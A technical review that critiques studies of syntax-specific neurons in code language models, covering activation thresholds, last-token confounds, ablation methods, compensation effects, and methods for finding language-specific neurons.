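Every group has about one shared neuron per concept (6 neurons for 6 concepts, 23 for 18 and 36 for 34). A single neuron that is active on all Python code would produce nearly the same counts. The released masks identify the neurons, so anyone could check whether the same one recurs.

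Such a neuron would also weaken another finding. All 106 concepts have a non-empty set *A* at all nine settings, and Wilam takes this as evidence that the model has dedicated neurons for each. Wilam argues that random sets of the same density would share no neurons after so many intersections. That is true of independent random sets, but an always-active neuron survives every intersection without responding specifically to any construct. A fairer comparison would intersect the sets from prompts drawn at random from different constructs. Wilam's later redesign, *Calibrated concept profiles*, includes a similar check that shuffles the construct and contrast labels. Wilam interprets the real result only if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

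*CSP-Atlas* describes its 1,276 pairs as the full product of 43 constructs and 63 builtins, but 43 × 63 is 2,709. The data card repeats 1,276 without explanation. The prompts cover 47% of the possible pairs, or an average of about 30 builtins per construct. This could affect the results because adding sets to an intersection can only shrink it, so a construct paired with ten builtins would tend to keep more neurons than one paired with sixty, regardless of what the model has learned.

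### The last token

Wilam reads the activation at the last token. This activation can reflect the whole prompt, but it also depends on the token itself, and the two kinds of prompt may end with different tokens.

A neuron that is active whenever the input ends in the word `pass` could count as concept-only without responding to the construct at all. A real use of the statement may well end with `pass`, but only one of the five made-up lines does. The others end with a quotation mark, a 5, a brace and a bracket. The neuron would therefore be active for most real uses but for only about one contrast prompt in five, so with *C* at 80% it would count as concept-only. It would drop out of *A* if more than a fifth of the versions had code added after the construct, but *CSP-Atlas* does not report how many did.

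The same problem could explain the builtins' low scores. The set for `len` contains only neurons that are active across many constructs. Code with different constructs ends in different ways, so any neuron tied to a particular ending drops out. The set for `pass` combines different builtins with a single construct, so its prompts may still end alike. Wilam gives a related explanation, that intersecting over constructs removes neurons specific to a builtin's role in any one of them. The near-zero fractions are therefore weak evidence that the model fails to distinguish a call to `len` from the word "len" in a string.

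### Active or inactive

Reducing each activation to "active" or "inactive" discards its sign and size, both of which can carry meaning in the sparse model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows an MLP neuron whose most positive activations are on the keyword `for` and whose most negative ones are on the builtin `sorted`. A threshold on absolute values would treat these as the same response. This neuron may be a hidden unit, but the same could happen with an output dimension.

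In the bracket-counting circuit, the strength of one signal encodes how deeply a list is nested. That circuit comes from the same model that Wilam studied, according to OpenAI's model card, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* warns that not all features in weight-sparse models can be reduced to on or off.

Under OpenAI's training method, the model also generally keeps only the quarter of values that are largest in absolute size at each point in a block, and sets the rest to zero. A neuron can therefore be inactive in a contrast prompt because other neurons had larger values, even if its own input hardly changed.

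The contrast prompts may also be strange input for this model. Lin and colleagues ran it on existing Python datasets, where strings, comments and variable names often contained words that were not in its training data. The strongest activations made no sense, and they had to simplify the code to get interpretable results. Most of Wilam's contrast prompts place the keyword in strings, comments or names. Wilam used prediction error to discard unusual construct prompts but describes no such filter for the contrast prompts. A neuron may therefore be inactive on them only because the text is unfamiliar.

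### Six statements and four tiers

Wilam also clustered the concepts by the Jaccard similarity of their sets of concept-only neurons. At layer 3, cutting the cluster tree into four groups puts the six short statements in the same group, although they have little in common in meaning (`import` loads a module, while `break` leaves a loop). Wilam concludes that the model groups them because each is "atomic", a single statement with no nested body, and that the model's internal organisation follows computational structure instead of meaning.

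That conclusion holds less well at later layers, including layer 5, where the six are still closer to each other than to other concepts but fall into at least two of the four groups.

"Atomic" is also a doubtful label. `return x` is a single statement with no body, like `assert x`, yet Wilam places `return` among the 18 other constructs. If the grouping depended on lacking a nested body, `return` should have joined the six. Prompts for `break`, `continue` and `pass` may also end similarly, which could bring them together at the last token.

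As further support, Wilam counts the layers in which each concept is significantly closer to its nearest neighbours than chance would predict. `break` comes first, with three layers out of eight, followed by `from … import` and `assert`. The other three short statements tie with many other concepts. But the test uses a 5% significance level at each layer, so with 106 concepts and eight independent tests each, about six concepts would have at least two significant layers by chance alone, and there is a fair chance that one would have three.

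From these results Wilam builds a hierarchy of four tiers, shown here with the concept fractions at layer 5.

| Tier | Concepts | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 constructs without a keyword, such as assignments and calls | not measured | not measured |
| 2 | Six short statements | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 18 other constructs with keywords | 9.0% | 58.2% |
| 4 | Builtins | 3.0% | 0% |

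The constructs in the top tier have no keyword to place in a contrast prompt, but they do have characteristic tokens. An assignment contains `=`, a call contains brackets, and a list comprehension contains `for`, so a neuron that responds only to tokens could be active for all of them. The tier therefore rests on Wilam's assumption that the model must recognise these constructs by structure because they lack a keyword.

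The gap between the second and third tiers is large at the low threshold and almost disappears at the high one. Only the gap between keyword constructs and builtins holds at every setting, and the intersection procedure may produce some of that gap by itself.

### Two ordinary models, two languages

Both studies are single-author preprints with public code and data. The follow-up's code, *Atlas2x2*, includes 39 tests that compare the published numbers with stored results. These tests can catch arithmetic errors, but not problems with the prompts or the method. No independent group appears to have replicated either study, so the follow-up is the closest thing to a test of *CSP-Atlas*.

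It applies the same method to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which has 32. Wilam tested 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts in each model. Rust is a stricter language that marks blocks with braces and requires types in many places where Python doesn't. The table shows the mean concept fraction for each group. The Rust "objects" replace Python's builtins and include types such as `Vec`.

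| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short statements | 31.4% | 14.4% | 29.4% | 26.4% |
| Other constructs | 9.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 21.3% |
| Builtins or objects | 2.4% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| All | 7.4% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 20.1% |

The tiers keep their order for Python in Qwen but not in DeepSeek, where the short statements score slightly below the other constructs. In Rust, the three groups score much closer together.

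To compare the models, Wilam ranked the concepts in each by concept fraction and correlated the ranks. The correlation was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 means the same order in both models and 0 means no relation. Wilam concludes that the task largely determines which constructs get their own neurons, whichever model learns it.

For Python, most of this agreement could come from the difference between constructs and builtins. If all 24 constructs outranked all 34 builtins in both models, and the order within each group were random, the correlation would be about 0.73, which is higher than the observed value. The Rust figure is better evidence because the groups there differ less. But both models were given the same prompts, so if the prompts for one construct tend to be longer than their contrast prompts or to end differently, that could raise the construct's fraction in both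 models.

Wilam also reports that the mean concept fraction is 2.9 times as high in Rust as in Python for Qwen, and 2.1 times as high for DeepSeek. The largest increases are for `return` (7.2 times), `for` (5.1) and `if` (4.4). In Wilam's view, a Python keyword such as `for` is ambiguous, while Rust's stricter syntax makes the construct more distinctive, so more neurons are specific to it.

Builtins account for much of the overall difference. Python's builtins score near zero, while Rust's objects score close to 20%. Without these two groups, the factor drops to about 1.7 in Qwen and 1.5 in DeepSeek. The last token may also explain the rest. A Rust loop ends with a closing brace, while a Python loop ends with whatever its last line contains, so the intersection may keep more neurons tied to the ending in Rust. In Qwen, linear probes can distinguish real uses from stray keywords even at the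 first layer, which suggests that the two sets of prompts differ in some simple way.

### One threshold for every layer

The models differ most strikingly in where the concept fraction peaks. In Qwen it peaks around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In DeepSeek it peaks at layers 6 and 7 for both languages, about a fifth of the way through. Wilam concludes that the models process constructs at different depths.

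This depends on using ε = 0.5 in every layer of both models. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.6 for a construct and 0.4 for its stray keyword. The table shows what happens if we multiply both activations by the same number.

| Scale | Construct | Stray keyword | Classification at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.3 | 0.2 | in neither set |
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | concept-only |
| Doubled | 1.2 | 0.8 | shared |

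The neuron distinguishes the construct equally well in all three cases, but the method calls it concept-only in just one.

The overall scale of these activations is also partly arbitrary. Both models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each block processes it. If we doubled the input vectors and everything the blocks add to them, the predictions would stay practically the same, but the threshold would select different neurons.

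The follow-up suggests that scale is a real problem. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every neuron passes the threshold for the six short statements, while in DeepSeek almost none do until layers 10 to 12. DeepSeek's concept fraction therefore peaks in layers where very few neurons pass, so the peak may depend on a handful of neurons, as the 62.5% did in the sparse model.

Wilam chose a threshold of 0.5 because nearly every neuron was active at 0.001, and the concept fractions were close to zero at 0.1. In the sparse model, the ranking of concepts held across nine settings, but here only one of the three thresholds gave a usable result. The consistency filter had no effect because every neuron above the threshold was above it in all 50 versions.

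A fixed threshold therefore can't establish that the two models process constructs at different depths. One could instead select the same percentage of neurons in each layer, or measure each activation against that neuron's normal range. Wilam takes the second approach in *Calibrated concept profiles* and criticises earlier studies there for using thresholds without a unit.

The same objection applies to how the sets grow from layer to layer. In Qwen, the number of active neurons spikes at layers 2 and 3 for the six short statements and for no other Python concepts. For the same statements in DeepSeek, it rises smoothly from layer 10. Wilam presents the Qwen pattern as a replication of the atomic group. But in Rust, the only two concepts with such a spike are `use`, which imports a name, and `super`, which refers to a parent module. Rust's `break` and `continue` don't have one, although they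 are as atomic as Python's.

### Neurons shared between Python and Rust

A model that encodes the concept of a loop, and not just a particular spelling or layout, might use the same neurons for loops in both languages. To test this, Wilam paired seven kinds of construct across the two languages. For each pair, the sharing fraction is the number of concept-only neurons the two sets share divided by the size of the smaller set, averaged over layers.

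| Kind of construct | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 52.5% | 34.0% |
| Branching | 51.7% | 27.1% |
| Return | 50.3% | 17.7% |
| Type definition | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| Loop control | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| Module import | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Function definition | 14.9% | 3.8% |

Wilam counts a pair as sharing neurons if its fraction is above 10%. All seven pairs pass in DeepSeek, and all but function definition pass in Qwen. Wilam suggests that Python's `def` and Rust's `fn` look too different for Qwen to treat them alike.

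Some overlap would occur by chance. If the larger set contains 15% of a layer's neurons, about 15% of a random set will also be in it, which is already above the cut-off. DeepSeek's average is 1.94 times Qwen's, and differences in set size could explain part of that gap. The best comparison would be mismatched pairs, such as Python's `import` and Rust's loops. If those share far fewer neurons than matched pairs do, the overlap reflects the construct. Without that comparison, the high values for iteration and branching are suggestive, and Qwen's low values mean little.

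### A cluster of Rust types and traits

Wilam found that nine Rust concepts have very similar sets of concept-only neurons at layer 14 of Qwen: `Enum`, `Send`, `Option`, `Iterator`, `Copy`, `Eq`, `Drop`, `Debug` and `ToString`. This group doesn't correspond to any single type of syntax. Most of the nine are traits, which in Rust specify what a type can do. `Copy`, for instance, marks types that a program can duplicate by copying their bits.

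The average Jaccard similarity within this group is 0.535, compared with 0.112 across 10,000 random groups of nine concepts. Fewer than one in 1,000 random groups matched the real group's average. Wilam interprets the group as knowledge of Rust's type system that goes beyond surface syntax.

The group came from the clustering, so comparing it with random groups overstates the evidence. Any tight cluster picked from a tree will have higher similarity than groups picked at random. A stricter test would cluster shuffled data many times and compare the real group with the tightest one found each time. The group's similarity is high enough that it might well pass this test.

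The name for the group is harder to defend. `Display`, `Default`, `Hash` and `Read` are traits too, but Wilam assigns them to a separate group for data definition, along with the keyword `trait` itself. The concepts in that group are only slightly more similar to each other than chance (0.199). If the neurons encoded traits in general, `Display` should belong with `Debug`, which does nearly the same job. The nine concepts may share something narrower, such as similar prompts.

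Wilam found no such cluster in DeepSeek at layer 14. But if the models process constructs at different depths, layer 14 isn't the equivalent place to look.

### One keyword with two tokens

*Calibrated concept profiles* changes the method for OpenCoder-1.5B. It reads hidden units at the first token of the construct, which avoids the problem of how a prompt ends. The contrast prompts also include the keyword in another grammatical role, such as the `for` of a list comprehension, which is a harder and more relevant comparison than the keyword in a string. Wilam tried to give both sets of prompts the same mix of surrounding constructs, but did not succeed for statements that contain a body, such as loops.

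OpenCoder has two tokens for `for`, one indented and one at the left margin, which also gives a direct way to separate a construct from its token. A neuron that responds only to the loop should respond to both tokens, while a neuron that responds only to a particular token should respond to just one of them.

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam took the 5% of neurons that respond most to the loop with each token and compared the two sets. Repeating the measurement with new surrounding code gives an overlap of about 84%, which is the most one could expect. For the `for` loop, the overlap between the two tokens' sets was 44% of this maximum early in training and 59% after two trillion training tokens. The overlap also grew for all 11 other constructs that Wilam could test this way, and ended between 44% for `match` and 71% for `try`.

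These overlaps are much larger than those between different constructs, which are roughly 4% to 11% in the paper's figures before dividing by the maximum. Many of the neurons therefore respond to the loop regardless of which token introduces it. A large minority depend on the token or on something that goes with it. For example, an indented loop is usually inside a function or another block, so neurons that track nesting would differ between the two sets even if they ignored the token.

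## What happens when the neurons for one construct are switched off?

Wilam switched off Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's concept-only neurons for Python constructs to test whether the model relies on them. Removing the neurons for `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert` made predictions worse, but only by about 5% at most. For `try` and `while`, removing random neurons improved them by a similar amount.

A study of English and four other natural languages gives better evidence that particular neurons help with grammar. Other experiments show that ablation can understate a component's importance, because the rest of the network partly compensates for the loss.

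### What to put in the neuron's place

Zero ablation replaces a neuron's activation with 0, mean ablation with the neuron's average over some reference inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale:

- dose = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

Here *v* is the replacement value, *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's values on two contrasting inputs, and Δ is its value on the second input minus its value on the first. A dose of +1 keeps the neuron at its value on the first input, and a dose of −1 gives it its value on the second.

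Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 in a real `while` loop and 1 when only the word "while" occurs, so *m* is 2 and Δ is −2.

| Replacement in the loop | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | +1 |
| Mean over both kinds of input | 2 | 0 |
| Value from the keyword-only input | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Only the difference of 2 carries information about the loop, but zero ablation also removes the 1 that both inputs share. The problem is worse for a neuron that barely distinguishes the inputs. If its values are 2 and 1.9, setting it to zero is a dose of −39, and the ablation mostly shows how the model behaves when a value is missing.

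Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one side effect of such values. Before making a prediction, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so if an ablation shrinks the hidden state, the rescaling amplifies what is left. They ablated an attention head in a small Pythia model and looked at the tokens where the head contributed most. Zero ablation shrank the hidden state on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been supporting that token. They suggest avoiding zero ablation for this reason.

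*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also describes zero ablation as too aggressive. When it was used, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a gentler alternative, replacing a component's output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least, so any remaining damage can't be due to a badly chosen constant.

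### What a selective result has to rule out

Predictions in `while` loops could get worse after an ablation for several reasons. The table below gives made-up values for the change in the log-probability of the correct token after two ablations. A change of −0.50 multiplies the probability by *e*^−0.50, or about 0.61.

| Neurons removed | `while` loops | The word "while" | `for` loops |
|---|---|---|---|
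| 300 "while" neurons | −0.50 | −0.02 | −0.45 |
| 300 random neurons | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

Switching off 300 random neurons does little harm, though a researcher would need to test many random sets to know how much their effects vary. The second column shows that the chosen neurons matter for the construct and not for the keyword alone. But the last column shows that they matter almost as much for `for` loops, so they serve loops in general, not just `while` loops as the other columns alone would suggest.

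### Seven constructs in Qwen

Wilam used the first two controls. The neurons were the concept-only MLP output dimensions from the comparison of real constructs with stray keywords. Each layer has 3,584 output dimensions. Wilam set a construct's neurons in one layer to zero, then measured the probability of a target token on prompts with the construct and on prompts with only its keyword. The paper doesn't specify the target token. The table shows the result for the layer with the largest effect.

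| Construct | Layer | Neurons removed | Share of layer | Effect | Effect of random set | Wilam's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 21 | 72 | 2.0% | −0.054 | −0.007 | pass |
| `try` | 20 | 473 | 13.2% | −0.053 | +0.066 | pass |
| `while` | 19 | 299 | 8.3% | −0.051 | +0.042 | pass |
| `assert` | 18 | 176 | 4.9% | −0.032 | +0.004 | pass |
| function definition | 20 | 86 | 2.4% | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
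| `for` | 21 | 44 | 1.2% | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
| `break` | 19 | 362 | 10.1% | −0.032 | −0.066 | fail |

Each effect is the change in log-probability on construct prompts minus the change on keyword-only prompts. For `import`, the effect of −0.054 means that the target became about 5% less probable on construct prompts relative to keyword-only prompts (*e*^−0.054 ≈ 0.95). If the keyword-only prompts were unaffected, a probability of 50% on construct prompts would fall to about 47%. But the table doesn't distinguish this case from one in which log-probability fell by 1.054 on construct prompts and 1.000 on keyword-only prompts, which would mean heavy damage to both.

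The random sets are the main reason for doubt. Removing 473 random neurons raised the `try` contrast by 0.066, a larger change than the −0.053 from removing the chosen neurons. Wilam counts this as a clear pass because the two effects had opposite signs. But removing 362 random neurons lowered the `break` contrast by 0.066. If large random sets can shift a contrast in either direction, another random set might well have produced the −0.053 observed for `try`. Wilam gives one value per construct for the random sets and no measure of their spread, so the table doesn't show how likely that is.

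The results for the smaller sets of neurons are more convincing. Removing the `import` neurons has nearly eight times the effect of removing the same number of random neurons, and for `assert` the ratio is eight. The ratio for `for`, which Wilam calls marginal, is higher than for `try` or `while`, because removing 44 random neurons has a tiny effect too.

Wilam attributes the failure of `break` to the token's rarity. In this explanation, the model predicts `break` from general context, so removing any large set of neurons at layer 19 makes that prediction worse. That could be true, but noise would explain both this result and the positive values for `try` and `while`.

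The choice of neurons may also have produced part of the effect. Concept-only neurons have absolute activations above 0.5 on construct prompts and usually smaller ones on keyword-only prompts. Setting them to zero is therefore a bigger change on construct prompts, whatever the neurons do. Random neurons have no such built-in difference, so a stricter control would use random neurons whose activations differ by the same amount between the two kinds of prompt. Alternatively, Wilam could have replaced each activation with its value on a matching keyword-only prompt, which would be a dose of −1.

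Reporting the layer with the largest effect makes the results look stronger too. The model has 28 layers, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be large by chance. A fair comparison would also require testing each random set at every layer and using its largest effect. Wilam points out that the four clear passes peak at layers 18 to 21, close to where the concept fraction peaks. But layers with a high concept fraction also tend to have more neurons to remove, which could also explain why the peaks are close.

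Wilam calls the result a double dissociation. In neuropsychology, the term usually refers to two kinds of damage, each impairing the ability that the other spares. The published test removes only the construct's neurons. A double dissociation in this sense would also require showing that removing the keyword's neurons harms the keyword-only prompts more than the construct.

It also lacks the third control. It compares a construct with its own keyword, so it doesn't show that removing the `while` neurons leaves `for` intact. A fuller test would remove each construct's neurons in turn and measure the damage to all seven constructs. If the neurons are specific to one construct, removing them should damage that construct most.

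Wilam ran the ablation only on Python in Qwen because that combination has the clearest layer profile. DeepSeek-Coder has no clear peak layer, and Wilam thinks it would need ablations across several layers.

### Neurons for subject-verb agreement

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) avoided several of these problems in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* by swapping activations between matched sentences. They studied subject-verb agreement, as in "the doctor near the cars observes it" and "the doctors near the cars observe it". The models were multilingual BERT, the generative model XGLM, and separate BERT-type models for English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish.

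The procedure for one neuron has four steps:

1. Give the model the sentence with "doctor" and compute *y*, the probability of "observe" divided by the probability of "observes".
2. Change "doctor" to "doctors" and record the neuron's activation.
3. Return to the original sentence, but give this one neuron its activation from the plural sentence.
4. Compute *y* again. The neuron's effect is the new *y* divided by the old *y*, minus 1.

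If *y* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5. The replacement value comes from a natural sentence that differs from the original only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Mueller and colleagues averaged the effect over up to 200 sentences for each sentence structure. They count 9,984 neurons in multilingual BERT, which is again 13 × 768, so these neurons are coordinates of vectors as wide as the hidden state, not MLP hidden units.

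In English, the sets of 30 neurons with the largest effects for each structure overlapped far more than chance would predict. Two random sets of 30 out of 9,984 would share at least one neuron less than 9% of the time. A neuron that helped when subject and verb were adjacent often also helped when other words stood between them, although the overlap varied and some neurons seemed specific to one structure.

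Mueller and colleagues also checked whether the neurons just track which words tend to occur together. One baseline used pairs such as "police officer" and "coaxial cable", and looked for neurons that changed the second word when their values were replaced with those from the other pair. Another used plausible descriptions, such as a red apple and a square television. The top neurons for these tasks had little or no overlap with the agreement neurons. They conclude that the agreement neurons don't track common word pairs in general, but don't consider this conclusive evidence that the neurons are specialised for syntax. A neuron could rank below the top 30 for word pairs and still have a moderate effect on them.

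The study also shows that adding up the effects of individual neurons can be misleading. Mueller and colleagues swapped the activations of progressively larger groups of neurons, starting with the strongest. With adjacent subjects and verbs in English, the effect in XGLM peaked when they had swapped 16.5% of the neurons. Swapping the rest as well reduced the effect, because many neurons weakly favour the wrong verb. In multilingual BERT, the effect peaked at about 340 but was close to 0 when every neuron was swapped. A model can therefore contain many neurons that strongly support correct grammar and still show little preference for it.

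When a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, almost every added group of neurons in XGLM increased the effect, so information about the distant subject seems to be spread across most of the network. Code also has nearby dependencies, such as the colon after `else`, and distant ones, such as the bracket that closes a long function call. Whether code models treat them differently in this way is an open question.

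### Closing the right number of brackets

Matching brackets is a simple case in which code syntax dictates the next token. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, investigated why language models still get it wrong. They gave seven models prompts such as this one, which needs three closing brackets:

```
#print the string 454
print(str(str(454
```

All the tokenizers have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to choose among four. The prompts for each bracket count differ only in the three-digit number, and 350 are used for training and 150 for the final test.

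Rai and colleagues measured how much each attention head and MLP hidden unit adds to the scores of the four tokens, without switching any components off. A component gets a prompt right if it raises the correct token's score at least as much as any of the other three. They call a component reliable on a task if it gets at least 70% of the prompts right. The table shows how accurate the full models were and how many components were reliable on two or more of the four tasks.

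| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets | Reliable heads | Reliable hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | 2 | 5 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | 7 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% | 4 | 2 |

Many more components are reliable on exactly one task, including 852 hidden units in CodeLlama. This number means little. A unit that always favours two closing brackets, whatever the input, would be right on every two-bracket prompt and wrong on all the others. Only components that succeed on at least two tasks must be responding to the prompt. (The paper's total of 131,072 units for CodeLlama is also too low. It equals 32 layers times the 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state, but one of the listed units is number 9,695 in its layer.)

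Head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama was right almost every time on all four tasks, better than the full model's average of 96%. The best hidden units succeeded on only two tasks each. Unit 11 in layer 19, for example, raises the single-bracket token when its activation is negative and both the three- and four-bracket tokens when it is positive. A hidden unit always writes along the same direction, and its activation sets only the sign and strength. It can therefore favour one end of its list of tokens or the other, but cannot pick out each of four answers. Most components had low precision, meaning they also raised wrong tokens.

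Rai and colleagues conclude that the errors arise when many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones. To test this, they multiplied the output of the most reliable components by 1.1 to 2. Boosting ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on both harder tasks from 0% to about 100%. Boosting 60 hidden units did not change its accuracy on the three-bracket task. With 20 heads boosted, scores on the general coding benchmark HumanEval changed little for CodeLlama (30.5% to 29.9%) and Pythia (10.4% to 11.0%), and rose for Llama 2 (11.6% to 17.1%).

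This shows that the heads can produce the right answer if they have enough influence, but testing whether the unmodified model depends on them would require removing them. The task is also narrow, and its prompts are so uniform that a head could succeed by responding to the number of times `str` occurs, without matching any brackets. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit of boosting.

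Results from Pythia suggest why removing a component might have little effect. Boosting either of two sets of four heads, with no head in common, raised four-bracket accuracy to about 100%. If both sets carry enough information to close the brackets, removing one may leave the answer unchanged, so each set would look unimportant when removed on its own.

### When other components make up for the loss

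Duplicate neurons hide a neuron's role even if nothing else in the model changes. Later layers can also respond to the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this response in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as a baseball player's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of", they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts.

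One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the answer's score by itself. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is removed and later layers can react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the answer's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

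Rushing and Nanda found the same thing for individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. They describe this compensation as incomplete and noisy. It varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the rescaling of the hidden state, which does not depend on any neuron changing its output.

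Another part came from a few neurons in the last MLP block. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the score falls by only 0.3. In one small model, different neurons did this on different prompts, and no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens tested.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that "repair" is the wrong word for this, because the opposing neurons do the same thing before and after the ablation. They tested four models on whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two MLP hidden units carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers changed the activations of these units in steps and measured how much other components contributed to the answer. Within the normal range of activations, the contribution *E*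 followed a straight line:

- *E* = *b* + γ × dose

For a component with intercept *b* = 1 and slope γ = −3, the contribution is −2 in the unmodified model (a dose of 1), +1 at a dose of 0 and +4 at a dose of −1. All three values lie on the same line. With an ordinary ablation, we see only the change from −2 to +1, so the component can look like a backup that switched on to support the answer. Of 81 components that could respond, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at other doses fairly well. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, so it may not apply to code.

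One of the four models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose relative of the model that Wilam tested. Two hidden units carried about 55% of its preference for the right answer, while removing 473 output dimensions for `try` from Wilam's model had an effect of about 5%. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast shows that compensation doesn't always reduce an ablation's effect to a few per cent.

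Constructs with fewer than about 20 concept-only neurons showed no measurable effect in Wilam's test. Wilam thinks the information about these constructs lies largely in neurons below the activation threshold, which the ablation leaves in place. The probes still recognise these constructs, and they do put weight on many of these neurons. To tell this explanation apart from compensation or disuse, a researcher could remove the weaker neurons too, including those in neighbouring layers, and then repeat the ablation with the later layers held at their original activations. If an effect appears only when the later layers are held fixed, those layers were compensating for the ablation.

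## Can one programming language be switched off without harming the others?

Some languages can be switched off largely without harming the others. When Yin and colleagues set 315 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, the share of Go problems it solved fell from 34.76% to 4.27%, while its Python score barely changed. Other languages are harder to separate. In the same model, removing the neurons for Python harms JavaScript almost as much as it harms Python. Wilam's ablations for single Python constructs had effects of about 5% at most.

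This bears on syntax because programming languages share many constructs but write them differently. Here is the first line of the same loop in three languages:

```
for x in xs:               # Python
for _, x := range xs {     // Go
for (const x of xs) {      // JavaScript
```

A neuron for loops in general should matter in all three languages, while one that matters only in Go may relate to Go's loop syntax, such as `:=` and `range`. But languages also differ in their library functions, naming habits and typical programs, so a Go-only neuron may have nothing to do with syntax.

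### Two ways to find the neurons

The older method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), comes from research on natural languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They run text in each language *k* through the model and record *p_k*, the share of tokens on which an MLP hidden unit is active, meaning that φ(*r′W*₁) is above zero. They divide these shares by their sum to get *p′_k*, which add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

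- LAPE = −Σ *p′_k* log *p′_k*

A neuron that is active mainly in one or two languages has a low LAPE. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest values. They also set a minimum activation probability, equal to the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. A neuron counts as specific to each language *k* in which its activation probability, *p_k*, exceeds this minimum.

Here are four made-up neurons with their activation probabilities in three languages.

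| Neuron | Python | JavaScript | Go | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

If the minimum activation probability is 0.55, neuron A is specific to Python. Neuron B has the highest possible entropy for three languages, so LAPE rejects it. Neuron C has the same entropy as A but is active too rarely to qualify. Neuron D can count as specific to both Python and JavaScript. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also notes that LAPE can assign a neuron to more than one language.

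For Llama 3.1 8B, Kargaran and colleagues set LAPE's minimum activation rate at 0.554, so a neuron has to be active on more than half of all tokens in at least one language. A neuron that responds only to Go's `:=` would be active on too few tokens to qualify. LAPE is therefore more likely to find neurons that are active throughout a Go file than neurons for a particular rule of Go's grammar.

Yin and colleagues designed their programming language specialization (PLS) score for code. For a neuron with activation *a* and a model with loss *L*, the score for a language is an average over code samples in that language:

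- PLS = average of |*a*| × |∂*L*/∂*a*|

The gradient ∂*L*/∂*a* measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the neuron's activation *a*. Setting the neuron to zero changes the loss by roughly −*a* × ∂*L*/∂*a*, so PLS estimates the size of an ablation's effect without performing the ablation. Because PLS uses absolute values, it can't distinguish neurons that help the model from neurons that hurt it.

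Yin and colleagues first discard neurons with low scores in every language. They then treat a neuron as specific to its highest-scoring language if that score is at least 1.5 times its second highest. Finally, they keep the top 1% by score.

| Neuron | PLS, Python | PLS, JavaScript | PLS, Go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | specific to Go |
| E | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | specific to Python |
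| F | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | not specific |

LAPE rejected only Neuron B, because it is active equally often in every language, even though its activation affects predictions most in Go. Neuron E barely passes LAPE's test, and removing it should do two-thirds as much damage to JavaScript as to Python.

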